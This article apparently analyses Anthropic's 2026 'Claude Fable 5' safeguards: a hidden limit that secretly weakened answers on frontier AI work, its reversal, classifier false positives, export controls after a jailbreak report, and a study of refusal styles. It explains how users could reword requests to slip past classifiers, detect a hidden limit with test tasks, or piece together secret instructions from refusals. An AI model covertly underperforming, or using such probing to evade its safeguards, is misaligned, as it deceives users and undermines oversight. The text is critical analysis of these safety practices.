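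Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, said the policy would hold back medicine. He imagined Fable telling someone working on Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". His claim goes further than the evidence supports, because the hidden safeguard targeted work on frontier language models. A medical lab training a small model on brain scans should not have been affected, and the visible biology filter would have hindered it much more. Still, the lab had no way to confirm that the hidden safeguard didn't affect it, and Neyshabur's wider argument was that concentrating such abilities in a few companies slows science.

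Other critics saw the measure as protection for Anthropic's business. Jeremy Howard, of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase its lead. He proposed instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for such work, and that everyone else have access to it. That would slow the leader but also help less careful developers catch up, which Anthropic said it feared. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, called Anthropic hypocritical for training its models on the open internet and then objecting when others trained on Claude's answers.

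The charge of self-interest is hard to prove or dismiss, because a limit on rivals serves both safety and profit. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. One design detail counts against the safety explanation. Anthropic said it was worried about developers with inadequate safeguards, but the limit depended on the subject of a request, so it would also have weakened answers for careful developers. The launch post described trusted access for cybersecurity and biology, but not for AI research.

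Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was more concerned about the effect on public trust in AI safety. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the view that safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". According to thezvi, Ball later said that Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that Fable's other restrictions were crude but basically necessary. The hidden limit gave even people who accepted the need for the other filters a reason to question Anthropic's motives.

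### The case for the restriction

The strongest reason for some restriction is that a company cannot take back help it has already given. If Fable helps a developer train a powerful model and the developer releases it without protections, Anthropic's filters on hacking and biology will matter less. A ban in the terms of service does little to stop a developer who is willing to lie.

How much Fable could speed up such a developer is uncertain. The system card concludes that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, and that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress for any sustained period. The restriction could still serve a purpose, since a tool can save a rival months of work without replacing its researchers. But these findings suggest that the danger was less immediate than the risk of a cyberattack, for which Anthropic had considered a visible safeguard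 sufficient.

After the backlash, Anthropic put more weight on national security. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards would stop adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. This justification is more specific than the one in the card and explains why chip design was on the list, but it is also narrower, since it does not justify weakening answers for a university in an allied country.

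Some observers thought the reaction was excessive. thezvi pointed out that nobody had to use Fable, that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, and that Anthropic was entitled to keep customers from using its product to build competing models. thezvi also argued that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output without telling users, for example by training models to avoid sexual material. That comparison is only partly convincing, because deliberately weakened training code can look complete, whereas a reader can usually see that a story avoids sex.

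However, thezvi agreed with the critics about the secrecy and called it a serious mistake. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of requests but made people worry about 3% of them, the worry could do more harm than the weaker answers. Users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. The Claude Code faults that spring had already made some of them suspicious.

### What the reversal changed

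Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic announced that Fable would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 when it flagged a request for frontier AI development. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." The change would begin that week, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. Users could report flags they thought were mistaken through Claude Code, the apps or an appeal form.

Critics therefore won disclosure, but the restriction remained, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* noted. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Flagged users in the apps now got an honest answer from a weaker model instead of a deliberately weakened answer from Fable. Anthropic never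 published how much the hidden safeguard reduced Fable's performance, so it is unclear which answer would usually have been better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision in a changelog dated 11 June. Comparing the revised section 1.5 with the quoted passages of the original shows what Anthropic rewrote.

| Section 1.5 | Original, 9 June | Revised, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable answers less effectively | An Opus model answers in the apps; the API refuses by default |
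| Notice to the user | None | The apps name the model; the API gives a reason |
| Methods | Prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning | A classifier that triggers the fallback |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure |
| Examples of restricted work | Pre-training systems, distributed training, chip design | The same |
| Main reasons | Risk from other developers; terms of service | The same |

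Anthropic had good reason to delete the old estimate, since it applied to a safeguard that no longer existed, but it did not provide a new one. The revised text says only that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Anthropic was also warning of more false positives, and the card no longer included a number that readers could use to judge the increase.

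The changelog lists two smaller edits to the section on sabotage of other AI developers. Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the original safeguard, and deleted the word "further" to make clear that this safeguard was no longer a different kind from Fable's others.

Section 7.6, on model welfare, still includes part of the hidden safeguard's history. Model welfare concerns whether an AI system might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic treats as unresolved. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. Mythos 5 also objected to the safeguard in interviews, and Anthropic says it resolved the main objections before launch.

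According to the changelog, Anthropic edited this section to show that the concerns applied to the earlier safeguard. The section now adds that Mythos 5 prefers the visible replacement but still has some concerns. Answers in such interviews are weak evidence of what a model experiences, if anything, and the card reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly questioned the reliability of its self-reports. The account of the prototypes is more useful to customers because it shows that weakening one of a model's abilities can disrupt its reasoning in unintended ways.

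The section's title calls these measures "competitive use safeguards", while section 1.5 describes them as safeguards for frontier AI development. The title's phrase may simply refer to the ban on competing models in the terms of service, but it suggests that people at Anthropic saw the measures at least partly as a limit on competitors.

### Does a visible safeguard have to be broader?

In a statement that thezvi quotes in full, Anthropic explained why it had first hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company could release it quickly "with very few false positives". Making the safeguard visible would therefore mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

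The reasoning is that a notice lets someone who is trying to get past the classifier see whether they have succeeded. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and acts on any score of 80 or more. A rival developer's request scores 90, and rewording can lower that to 75 before the request stops being useful. If Fable shows a notice for every fallback, the developer can keep rewording until the notices stop. To catch the reworded request, Anthropic would have to lower the threshold to 75, and the classifier would then also catch harmless requests that score from 75 to 79. If the safeguard is hidden, the developer doesn't know when a rewording has worked, so Anthropic may be able to leave the threshold at 80.

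thezvi accepts this argument and quotes two users who said they had learned which words to avoid. One wrote "for safety reasons" every few words and never said "improve". They may have been joking, but their messages show how people would use such feedback. The extra band of blocked requests is the same safety margin that Anthropic used in Fable's other filters.

However, secrecy gives less protection than this example implies. A rival lab could give Fable programming tasks with results that a computer can check, and compare its success rate on frontier AI work with its rate on similar ordinary work. About 80 tasks of each kind would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. A smaller fall would be harder to detect, but it would also slow the rival less. The system card had already disclosed that the limit existed, so a serious competitor would have known to look for it.

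Such testing takes more effort than reading a notice, so secrecy would still have slowed people down. But the labs with the computing power to train a frontier model are also the best funded, so they can most easily afford the tests. A graduate student whose work resembled frontier development would probably never run them. The hidden safeguard might therefore have misled harmless users for longer than it misled the developers Anthropic was worried about.

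Anthropic's claim of very few false positives is also hard to check. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of all affected traffic, whether harmless or not. As with Codex's silent rerouting, users could not see when the limit was applied, so they could not report mistakes. The visible version added notices and an appeal form, and users' reports could help Anthropic improve the classifier. Some of the increase in false positives might therefore be temporary, as Anthropic said it hoped.

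The number of false positives matters less than the harm they do. If making the safeguard visible produced ten times as many, users would still be better off overall if each silently weakened answer did more than ten times as much harm as a labelled fallback. It probably wouldn't for a quick factual question, but it easily could for a researcher who spends a week training a model with subtly worse code and then publishes the result. With a notice, that researcher could switch to another company's model the same afternoon. thezvi similarly judged that visible fallbacks in ten times as many cases would be less disruptive.

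Anthropic's weakest argument for hiding the safeguard was that a robust visible one would have taken longer to build. It could have postponed the release, or started with a visible filter that was too broad and narrowed it later, as it did for biology on the same day. A delay would have kept a very capable model from everyone, and a broad filter would have annoyed more AI researchers at launch. But Anthropic was wrong to treat those drawbacks as worse than secretly giving people weakened answers, as it conceded within two days.

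A visible safeguard probably needs a wider margin at first, but nobody has shown how much wider. Anthropic published no false-positive rate for either version. Users also had little time to compare them, because the company suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records.

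## Claude Fable 5 from July 2026: stricter filters, then looser ones

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline, its filters flagged more harmless programming requests than before, because Anthropic had strengthened them to satisfy the US government. Customers wanted fewer interruptions. Over the following months Anthropic loosened the filters on biology and cybersecurity, partly by making its classifiers more accurate and partly by allowing work it had blocked.

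### The export controls

On 12 June, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), from the newsletter The Batch, this was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

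Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reported that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. It concluded that the bypass had not exposed any of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart. The company had an interest in playing the finding down, but the comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test of how much an attacker would have gained.

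Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

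The 99% figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the filters caught overall. Anthropic also warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

### Why the safety margin was so wide

Anthropic explained in the same announcement why it had blocked so many harmless requests from the start. It designed its cybersecurity classifiers to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. The classifiers also blocked probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

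Anthropic mainly argued that most jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, which is likely to be harmless when the margin is wide. It was more worried about jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and most worried about a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. It put the Amazon finding in the mildest group and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

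By that account the margin had worked, but the government still restricted the model. A margin can absorb minor bypasses only if people outside the company agree that they are minor. After 12 June, Anthropic had to protect the margin itself, which meant extending the filter further into everyday programming. The stricter filter gave real protection if Anthropic was wrong about the Amazon report, but if it was right, the filter prevented little additional harm and the extra false positives in July served mainly to get Fable back on sale.

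Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks to prevent similar disputes. A jailbreak's score would depend on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to help develop the scale.

The other reason was speed. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. thezvi accepted this reasoning, arguing that the practical alternative to sending users back to Opus 5% of the time was leaving them on Opus all the time. This argument is strong for programmers who seldom set off the filter, but weak for biologists, because nearly all their questions went to Opus anyway.

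### "Came back nerfed"

Within days of Fable's return, some users said it had got worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model restricted coding tasks more and refused basic questions about biology. Others were angry that subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable and would soon have to pay extra for it. Anthropic extended subscribers' access until 12 July.

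The coding complaint matched a change Anthropic had announced. The biology complaint probably did not reflect a new restriction, since the biology filter had blocked almost all biology questions at launch and the July classifier dealt with cybersecurity. Fable had been available for only three days in June, so many people may have first run into the biology filter in July.

The claim that Fable "came back nerfed" drew support from BridgeBench, a set of coding tests on which its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Aigazine describes an earlier version with 130 tasks across debugging, algorithms, security, refactoring, code generation and interfaces. If the July version was similar and divided its tasks evenly, about 22 of them tested debugging. Even with 22 tasks, a 60-point fall would be too large to attribute to chance, provided the score is roughly the share of tasks the model solved.

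Many blocked requests probably counted as failures in Fable's debugging score. If Opus 4.8 had answered all of them, Fable's score could not have fallen far below Opus's own. Opus 4.8 is unlikely to score only 26 on debugging, because an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 60.1 across the earlier version of BridgeBench. If the blocked requests scored zero and Fable did as well as before on the rest, the filter must have blocked about 70% of the debugging tasks.

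That could easily happen to a tester who used the API without setting up a fallback. The rule for scoring blocked tasks matters, and it varied even among Anthropic's own tests. In the September benchmarks in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a blocked task scored zero on one test of computer use, while on most other tests an Opus model finished it.

The BridgeBench result is therefore good evidence that something had gone badly wrong for debugging requests, but it does little to show that Fable had become worse at debugging. Claude Code users with automatic switching would usually have received an answer from Opus 4.8, while a company whose software called the API without a fallback might have seen results much closer to the benchmark's.

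Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran its own comparison. Its write-up, *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, describes a setup in which blocked prompts went to Opus 4.8.

| Share of tasks completed on the first attempt | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, software engineering | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| – Connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| – Debugging with data from running software | 69.7% | 50.3% |
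| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, as one would expect from the new classifier. Fable lost about half of its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE. If Opus did as well on the rerouted tasks as it did on average, about half of all tasks were rerouted. Debugging accounts for half of the overall score, so the filter may have rerouted most of the debugging tasks. This estimate is rough, because Opus may be worse at debugging than its average suggests, and switching models partway through a task may itself cause failures.

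Mercor's results support a narrower complaint than "nerfed". A programmer investigating why a live service had failed got much less help from Fable in July than in June. Someone connecting two systems, or doing consulting or legal work, would hardly have noticed a difference. Fable also took first place on another coding benchmark after its return. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that it beat Opus 4.8 by about four points on a score that accounts for code quality, and did especially well at building new features.

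Testers had a similar problem before the suspension. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), also from The Batch, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model in June because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A published score for Fable could therefore partly or entirely reflect Opus's performance.

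### August: fewer biology questions sent to Opus

Anthropic loosened the biology filter first. On 6 August it updated the classifier in its own apps and API, with other companies' cloud services to follow. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter had become a running joke by then. Even after the update, one observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic reported that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

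Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier. Users could now expect Fable itself to answer most questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks.

The filter's main target did not change. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The August update combined a better classifier with a narrower safety margin. Only the narrower margin makes a harmful request easier to disguise, and Anthropic did not say how much each change contributed to the 85%.

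Anthropic also published no rate for missed harmful requests. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and research with both good and bad uses. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90%, and the difference matters greatly for a model that Anthropic believed could give a bioweapons developer help unavailable elsewhere.

The meaning of the 85% figure became less clear in September. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, at least five in six of the original biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic no longer thought it needed to block, unless the new classifier was missing many restricted ones.

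A fallback also made less difference to users than before, because Anthropic had released Opus 5 in July and was using it to answer the biology questions that Fable 5 could not. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), another article from The Batch, reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a broad index of useful tasks and Fable 5 scored 60. Most biology questions do not trigger a fallback on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. A student whose question went to Opus 5 in August probably lost little, even if the filter had made a mistake.

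### September: fewer security blocks, and a new rule

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought the main change for programmers. Anthropic said its cybersecurity safeguards produced "60% fewer false positives". Later in the announcement, it described this as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, which is a different measure because an intervention can be correct.

Part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 could look for vulnerabilities in source code, while Fable 5 had blocked such requests. In June, Anthropic had listed finding vulnerabilities as an example of the ambiguous work its classifiers were supposed to stop, so blocking it was not a false positive under the June rules. A change in the rules can make a filter look more accurate than it is.

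| Invented example: interventions by the filter | June rules | September rules |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | 40 | 0 |
| Harmless coding, wrongly flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Work that is still restricted | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Here the total falls by 60%, but the classifier's mistakes fall by only half, and the new rule accounts for two thirds of the improvement users see. Anthropic did not publish the real split.

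Anthropic published separate evidence that the classifier had become more accurate. For the Fable 5.1 system card, it collected security-related sessions from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive, such as fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, although it still blocked more than Opus 5. The filter had never been meant to block such work, so the permission to look for vulnerabilities can't explain the improvement.

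Anthropic defended the new rule by arguing that finding flaws in source code tends to help defenders, because the people who have a program's source code are mostly those who maintain it. Attackers more often have only the compiled version, the file that a computer runs. Fable 5.1 still blocked exploit writing, vulnerability searches in compiled programs, and penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The distinction is sensible but imperfect, since attackers can also read the source code of open-source software.

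The change also casts doubt on how necessary the July classifier was. The Amazon report that led to the export controls was largely about Fable identifying vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic let the public use a more capable model for much the same purpose. Either the risk had been small in June, as Anthropic said at the time, or the company had become more willing to accept it.

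Outside testers noticed the difference at once. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested the new model on tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails and wrote in *Agents on Rails* that "it does security work now". The remaining filters still lowered performance on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%.

### What Anthropic published about missed requests in September

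Anthropic released much more evidence on missed requests with Fable 5.1 than it had in August. The new classifiers' catch rate on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests was at the top of the scale. Fable 5.1 was about as hard as Fable 5 for an automated attacker to get past, with up to 400 attempts allowed per task. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did produce one with help from a weaker model.

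These results make it unlikely that the September changes opened a large gap in the filter. They are less useful for detecting a small one, because a classifier that already gets a perfect score could become slightly better or worse without the score changing. Anthropic had also begun to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so letting an attacker's search through no longer counted as a miss. The tests therefore measured how well the filter enforced the new rule, not whether the rule was safe.

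For the system card, Anthropic also tested the model's own refusals with the extra classifiers switched off. It used harmful and harmless requests across 16 subjects and seven languages. The tests through the API left out the safety instructions that the company's apps add to the system prompt.

| With the extra classifiers off | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it helped with, API | 3.06% | 5.33% |
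| Harmful requests it helped with, Claude's website | 0.46% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests it refused, API | 0.01% | 0% |
| Harmless requests it refused, Claude's website | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On the website, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests without giving noticeably more harmful help, as we would expect if its judgment had improved. Through the API, where false refusals were already very rare, it helped with more harmful requests. Anthropic graded the answers strictly, and many of those it marked as harmful also discouraged the user. Most of the shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, which Fable 5.1 tended to decline before giving practical details anyway.

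The launch announcement included the 60% and 85% reductions in unwanted blocks but not the increase from 3.06% to 5.33%. The looser cybersecurity and biology classifiers did not cause the increase, because these tests excluded them. The increase shows why a company that advertises fewer refusals should report missed harmful requests for each layer of its safeguards.

### Trusted access for biologists, and Fable 5.2

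The August and September updates did not help professional biologists much, because their work remained in the restricted category. In response, Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Vetted scientists could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research, while the model's other protections stayed in place. By 1 September Anthropic had enrolled the first participants. At that stage it offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so biologists elsewhere could not use the model's full abilities.

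The scheme resembles OpenAI's Daybreak for security work. Anthropic had a similar Cyber Verification Program, but in September it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow.

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and kept the same division. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the public model had strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while authorised organisations could use Mythos 5.2 without them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had recently expanded both verification programs, and organisations doing biomedical research or security work could apply. Vetting more people let Anthropic meet some of the demand for fewer restrictions without loosening the filter for everyone.

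Anthropic had good reason to be careful with the public version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from Anthropic's biology tests. In one test, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams had achieved with Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next level of biological risk. But as the model improves, each dangerous request that the filter misses can do more harm, so a filter with the same error rate gives less protection.

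False positives remained a problem in the autumn. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page covering Fable 5 and 5.1, tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work. The classifiers also check web pages and files that Claude reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude begins to answer, to make organised attacks on the filters more expensive. It charges for those about biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it says false positives are rarest, but not for those about cybersecurity. This suggests that the cybersecurity filter was still the least accurate in September, despite the improvements. Users can be charged for false positives in the other three areas.

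### Did complaints cause the loosening?

Before anyone had complained about the filters, Anthropic said in its 9 June launch post that it was working to reduce false positives "as quickly as we can". It repeated the promise when Fable returned. A company that starts with a broad filter and plans to narrow it will probably do so whether or not users protest, so the August and September changes are weak evidence that protest works.

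Complaints may still have influenced the speed and order of the changes. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Customers could also put pressure on Anthropic by using Claude less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company helps businesses choose between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The article describes the whole September release as an effort to keep customers.

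The government's influence is much easier to trace than that of users. The government restricted Fable on 12 June, and Anthropic had a stricter classifier ready within three weeks. Anthropic didn't loosen its filters on biology until August, or on coding until September.

Anthropic's June promise to reduce false positives explains the permission to look for vulnerabilities less well than it explains the other changes, because Anthropic had blocked that work deliberately. Customer pressure is a plausible reason, but Anthropic had already allowed the same work on Opus 5 in July and said it wanted to give defenders an advantage. It may have changed the rule because it reconsidered the risk, and complaints may have made the decision easier.

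## How companies tell users about measures that reduce capability

Companies have told users about safety measures in many ways, from a message in the conversation to a paragraph deep in a system card. These methods differ in how much users learn and whether they find out in time to switch models or distrust an answer.

| Method | What the user learns | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the conversation | Another model answered, or a filter blocked the request | Immediately | Fable 5 in Claude's apps |
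| Reason code sent to developers | Which kind of safeguard blocked the request | Immediately, if the developer passes it on | Fable 5 through the API |
| Help page | What a notice means and how to contest it | After looking it up | OpenAI's additional safety checks |
| Launch post | A measure exists, and perhaps how often it acts | At release | Fable 5's visible filters |
| System card | The reasons for a measure, and some test results | At release, for the few who read it | Fable 5's original hidden limit |
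| No notice | Only that something seems different | Perhaps never the cause | Replika's removal of erotic role-play |

A notice in the conversation is the most useful of these methods because users see it with the answer it concerns, without having to suspect anything first. Turley had said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users had to suspect something before they would ask. OpenAI later added notices in the conversation to Codex.

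Reason codes work well for developers but may never reach the people using their products. For example, Anthropic says that if a developer has turned on automatic fallback for Fable 5, the response data records when an Opus model answers instead. But a company that builds a tutoring app on Claude could show students the Opus answer without mentioning the switch, leaving them as uninformed as Codex subscribers were in February.

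Companies can use help pages for explanations that are too long for a notice. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that its safety-check messages came from automated systems and did not in themselves mean that the user had broken a rule. It also warned that the checks could apply across a whole account once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT. Someone who had done a lot of security work in Codex might therefore wait longer for an unrelated answer in ChatGPT, such as a recipe, and would probably not guess why.

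The page also shows how much users' complaints depend on the notice. Giving an answer a thumbs-down did not lift the checks on a user's account. To contest repeated blocks, users had to send OpenAI's support staff the exact message, the model's name, the time and, if possible, the request ID.

### Disappearing answers in Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio is a website for trying Google's Gemini models and building software with them. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* (2026), describes a filter that had begun erasing complete answers instead of stopping them partway. The change spoiled creative writing and role-play. One contributor wrote that Google had tightened the filter several times and that it now "simply deletes the entire message after generation".

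Users can tell from an erased answer that a filter has acted, but not which rule the text broke, whether Google had changed that rule, or whether a small edit would save the story. The thread's title is a question because users could not tell from the effect what had changed.

The contributor also complained about lower usage limits, shorter answers from Gemini 3.1 and poor results from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and had almost stopped using the site around March. Only the filter is clearly a safety measure. The limits could reflect a shortage of computing power, which the contributor also suspected, and the shorter answers could be meant to save money. Without a dated notice of the filter change, these problems all looked like a single decline.

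This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence of how often Google's filter erased harmless text. The contributor mentions no explanation from Google. Even a brief entry in a public list of changes would have answered the question in the title without Google having to loosen the filter.

### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules requiring their models to be open about declining a request. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its rules for model behaviour, says a model that can't fully answer should usually "briefly explain why it cannot provide a full answer" and then help as far as it safely can. If the user has stated a harmful purpose, a plain refusal is enough. Models also should not mislead people by withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

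Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, deals more directly with weakened answers. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear and avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector", though it need not give its reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI give different protection to people who use chatbots that other businesses build on their models. Anthropic wants Claude to tell these users what it can't help with, whatever the business has instructed, so they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's rule against misleading users is a default that explicit instructions can override, including instructions from the business or from OpenAI. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and in the approved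 answer the chatbot says it isn't sure.

These rules also apply mainly to the model, while many of the measures that users protested about are outside it. Five months after its constitution told Claude not to secretly weaken its answers, Anthropic did so itself with the hidden limit in Fable 5. This may not have technically violated the constitution, since the company was altering the answers and Claude was not choosing to weaken them. But that distinction didn't help users who received bad code, and Anthropic apologised within two days.

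In the same 2025 document, OpenAI said more broadly that users of its consumer products should be able to know the important rules behind its models' behaviour, and it committed to further transparency when it changes that behaviour significantly. The unannounced switches in Codex four months later fit badly with that commitment, although replacing one model with another is not quite the same as changing how a model behaves.

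Models also don't always follow written rules. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover the whole document, so compliance with the rule on declining openly could be higher or lower. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

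### Whether a notice helps attackers

The Model Spec contains an exception to openness, because a refusal can itself reveal a secret. Suppose someone lists three chemicals and a way of mixing them, and asks whether the mixture has any known use. If the model refuses only when the recipe makes a weapon, its refusal confirms that the recipe works. OpenAI wants the model to reply that it knows of no use for the mixture. It calls this a lie of omission and ranks it worse than refusing but better than revealing the dangerous or confidential information.

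A patient attacker can also piece together a secret instruction from many refusals. Each refusal gives away at most one yes-or-no answer, but the attacker could guess the next word repeatedly and treat a refusal as a sign of a correct guess. With 10,000 possible words and no hints, a 12-word instruction would take about 60,000 guesses on average. An attacker who tried likely words first would need far fewer.

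This argument works well for the chemical example, where the refusal confirms a specific fact, but it applies much less to an ordinary filter. When a filter blocks a request for a hacking program, the attacker gets no program and so knows the attempt failed, with or without a notice. Hiding the measure conceals the failure only if the system gives a plausible but weaker answer, as Fable 5 did at first.

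A company can also announce that it has blocked something without explaining what triggered the block. If the notice names only "cybersecurity", an honest programmer knows to try another model, but an attacker gets little help in rewording the request. Limits on repeated attempts, such as OpenAI's account-wide checks, also slow down probing. They are only a partial defence, because an attacker with a hundred accounts could get around them.

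OpenAI expects its exception to come up very rarely in normal use. A small exception seems justified for questions where a refusal would confirm a dangerous answer. But it doesn't justify hiding a limit on a whole field of work, because that would mostly mislead customers with harmless requests.

### How people react to different refusals

Openness may also make a refusal less pleasant to receive. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how 480 people in the United States reacted to five kinds of answer:

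- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal with an offer of related help
- "partial compliance", a general answer without usable details
- a full answer.

Each participant used four chatbots and made two prepared requests to each, which produced 3,840 ratings. The researchers gave one request in each pair a harmless motive and the other a harmful one. In one scenario, a participant asked for classic jokes, either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. One request in each pair received a full answer and the other received one of the four weaker kinds. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

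Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explained refusals and offers of related help fell in between, with explained refusals rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. How well the answer matched participants' expectations mattered far more than the motive they had been given, which made almost no difference.

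Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into writing thoughtful refusals and less into detecting users' intentions. But by their definition, a partially compliant chatbot gives a deliberately vague answer and never states that it is refusing, which they describe as creating an illusion of compliance. A model that followed their advice literally would break Anthropic's rule against presenting weakened work as its best, and probably OpenAI's rule against misleading by omission.

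The study may also make vagueness look better than it would in real use. Participants rated each answer immediately, in a single exchange about a task they had only been asked to imagine, so they had no reason to spend time following general advice and then discover that the chatbot had left out the important part. A person with a real problem might prefer a clear refusal because it would save them that time. The results may not apply outside the United States, and the researchers could not check how seriously participants took their assigned motives.

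Participants playing someone with harmful intentions also preferred full answers. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide for setting limits, though it may help a company word its refusals.

The researchers also examined why chatbots seldom use partial compliance. The nine language models they tested used it less than other kinds of refusal, and six systems that can score a model's answers during training often ranked it last among the refusals. The researchers see this as a conflict between training and users' preferences. The low rankings may also be partly desirable, since low scores for evasive answers discourage a habit that users would dislike if they noticed it.

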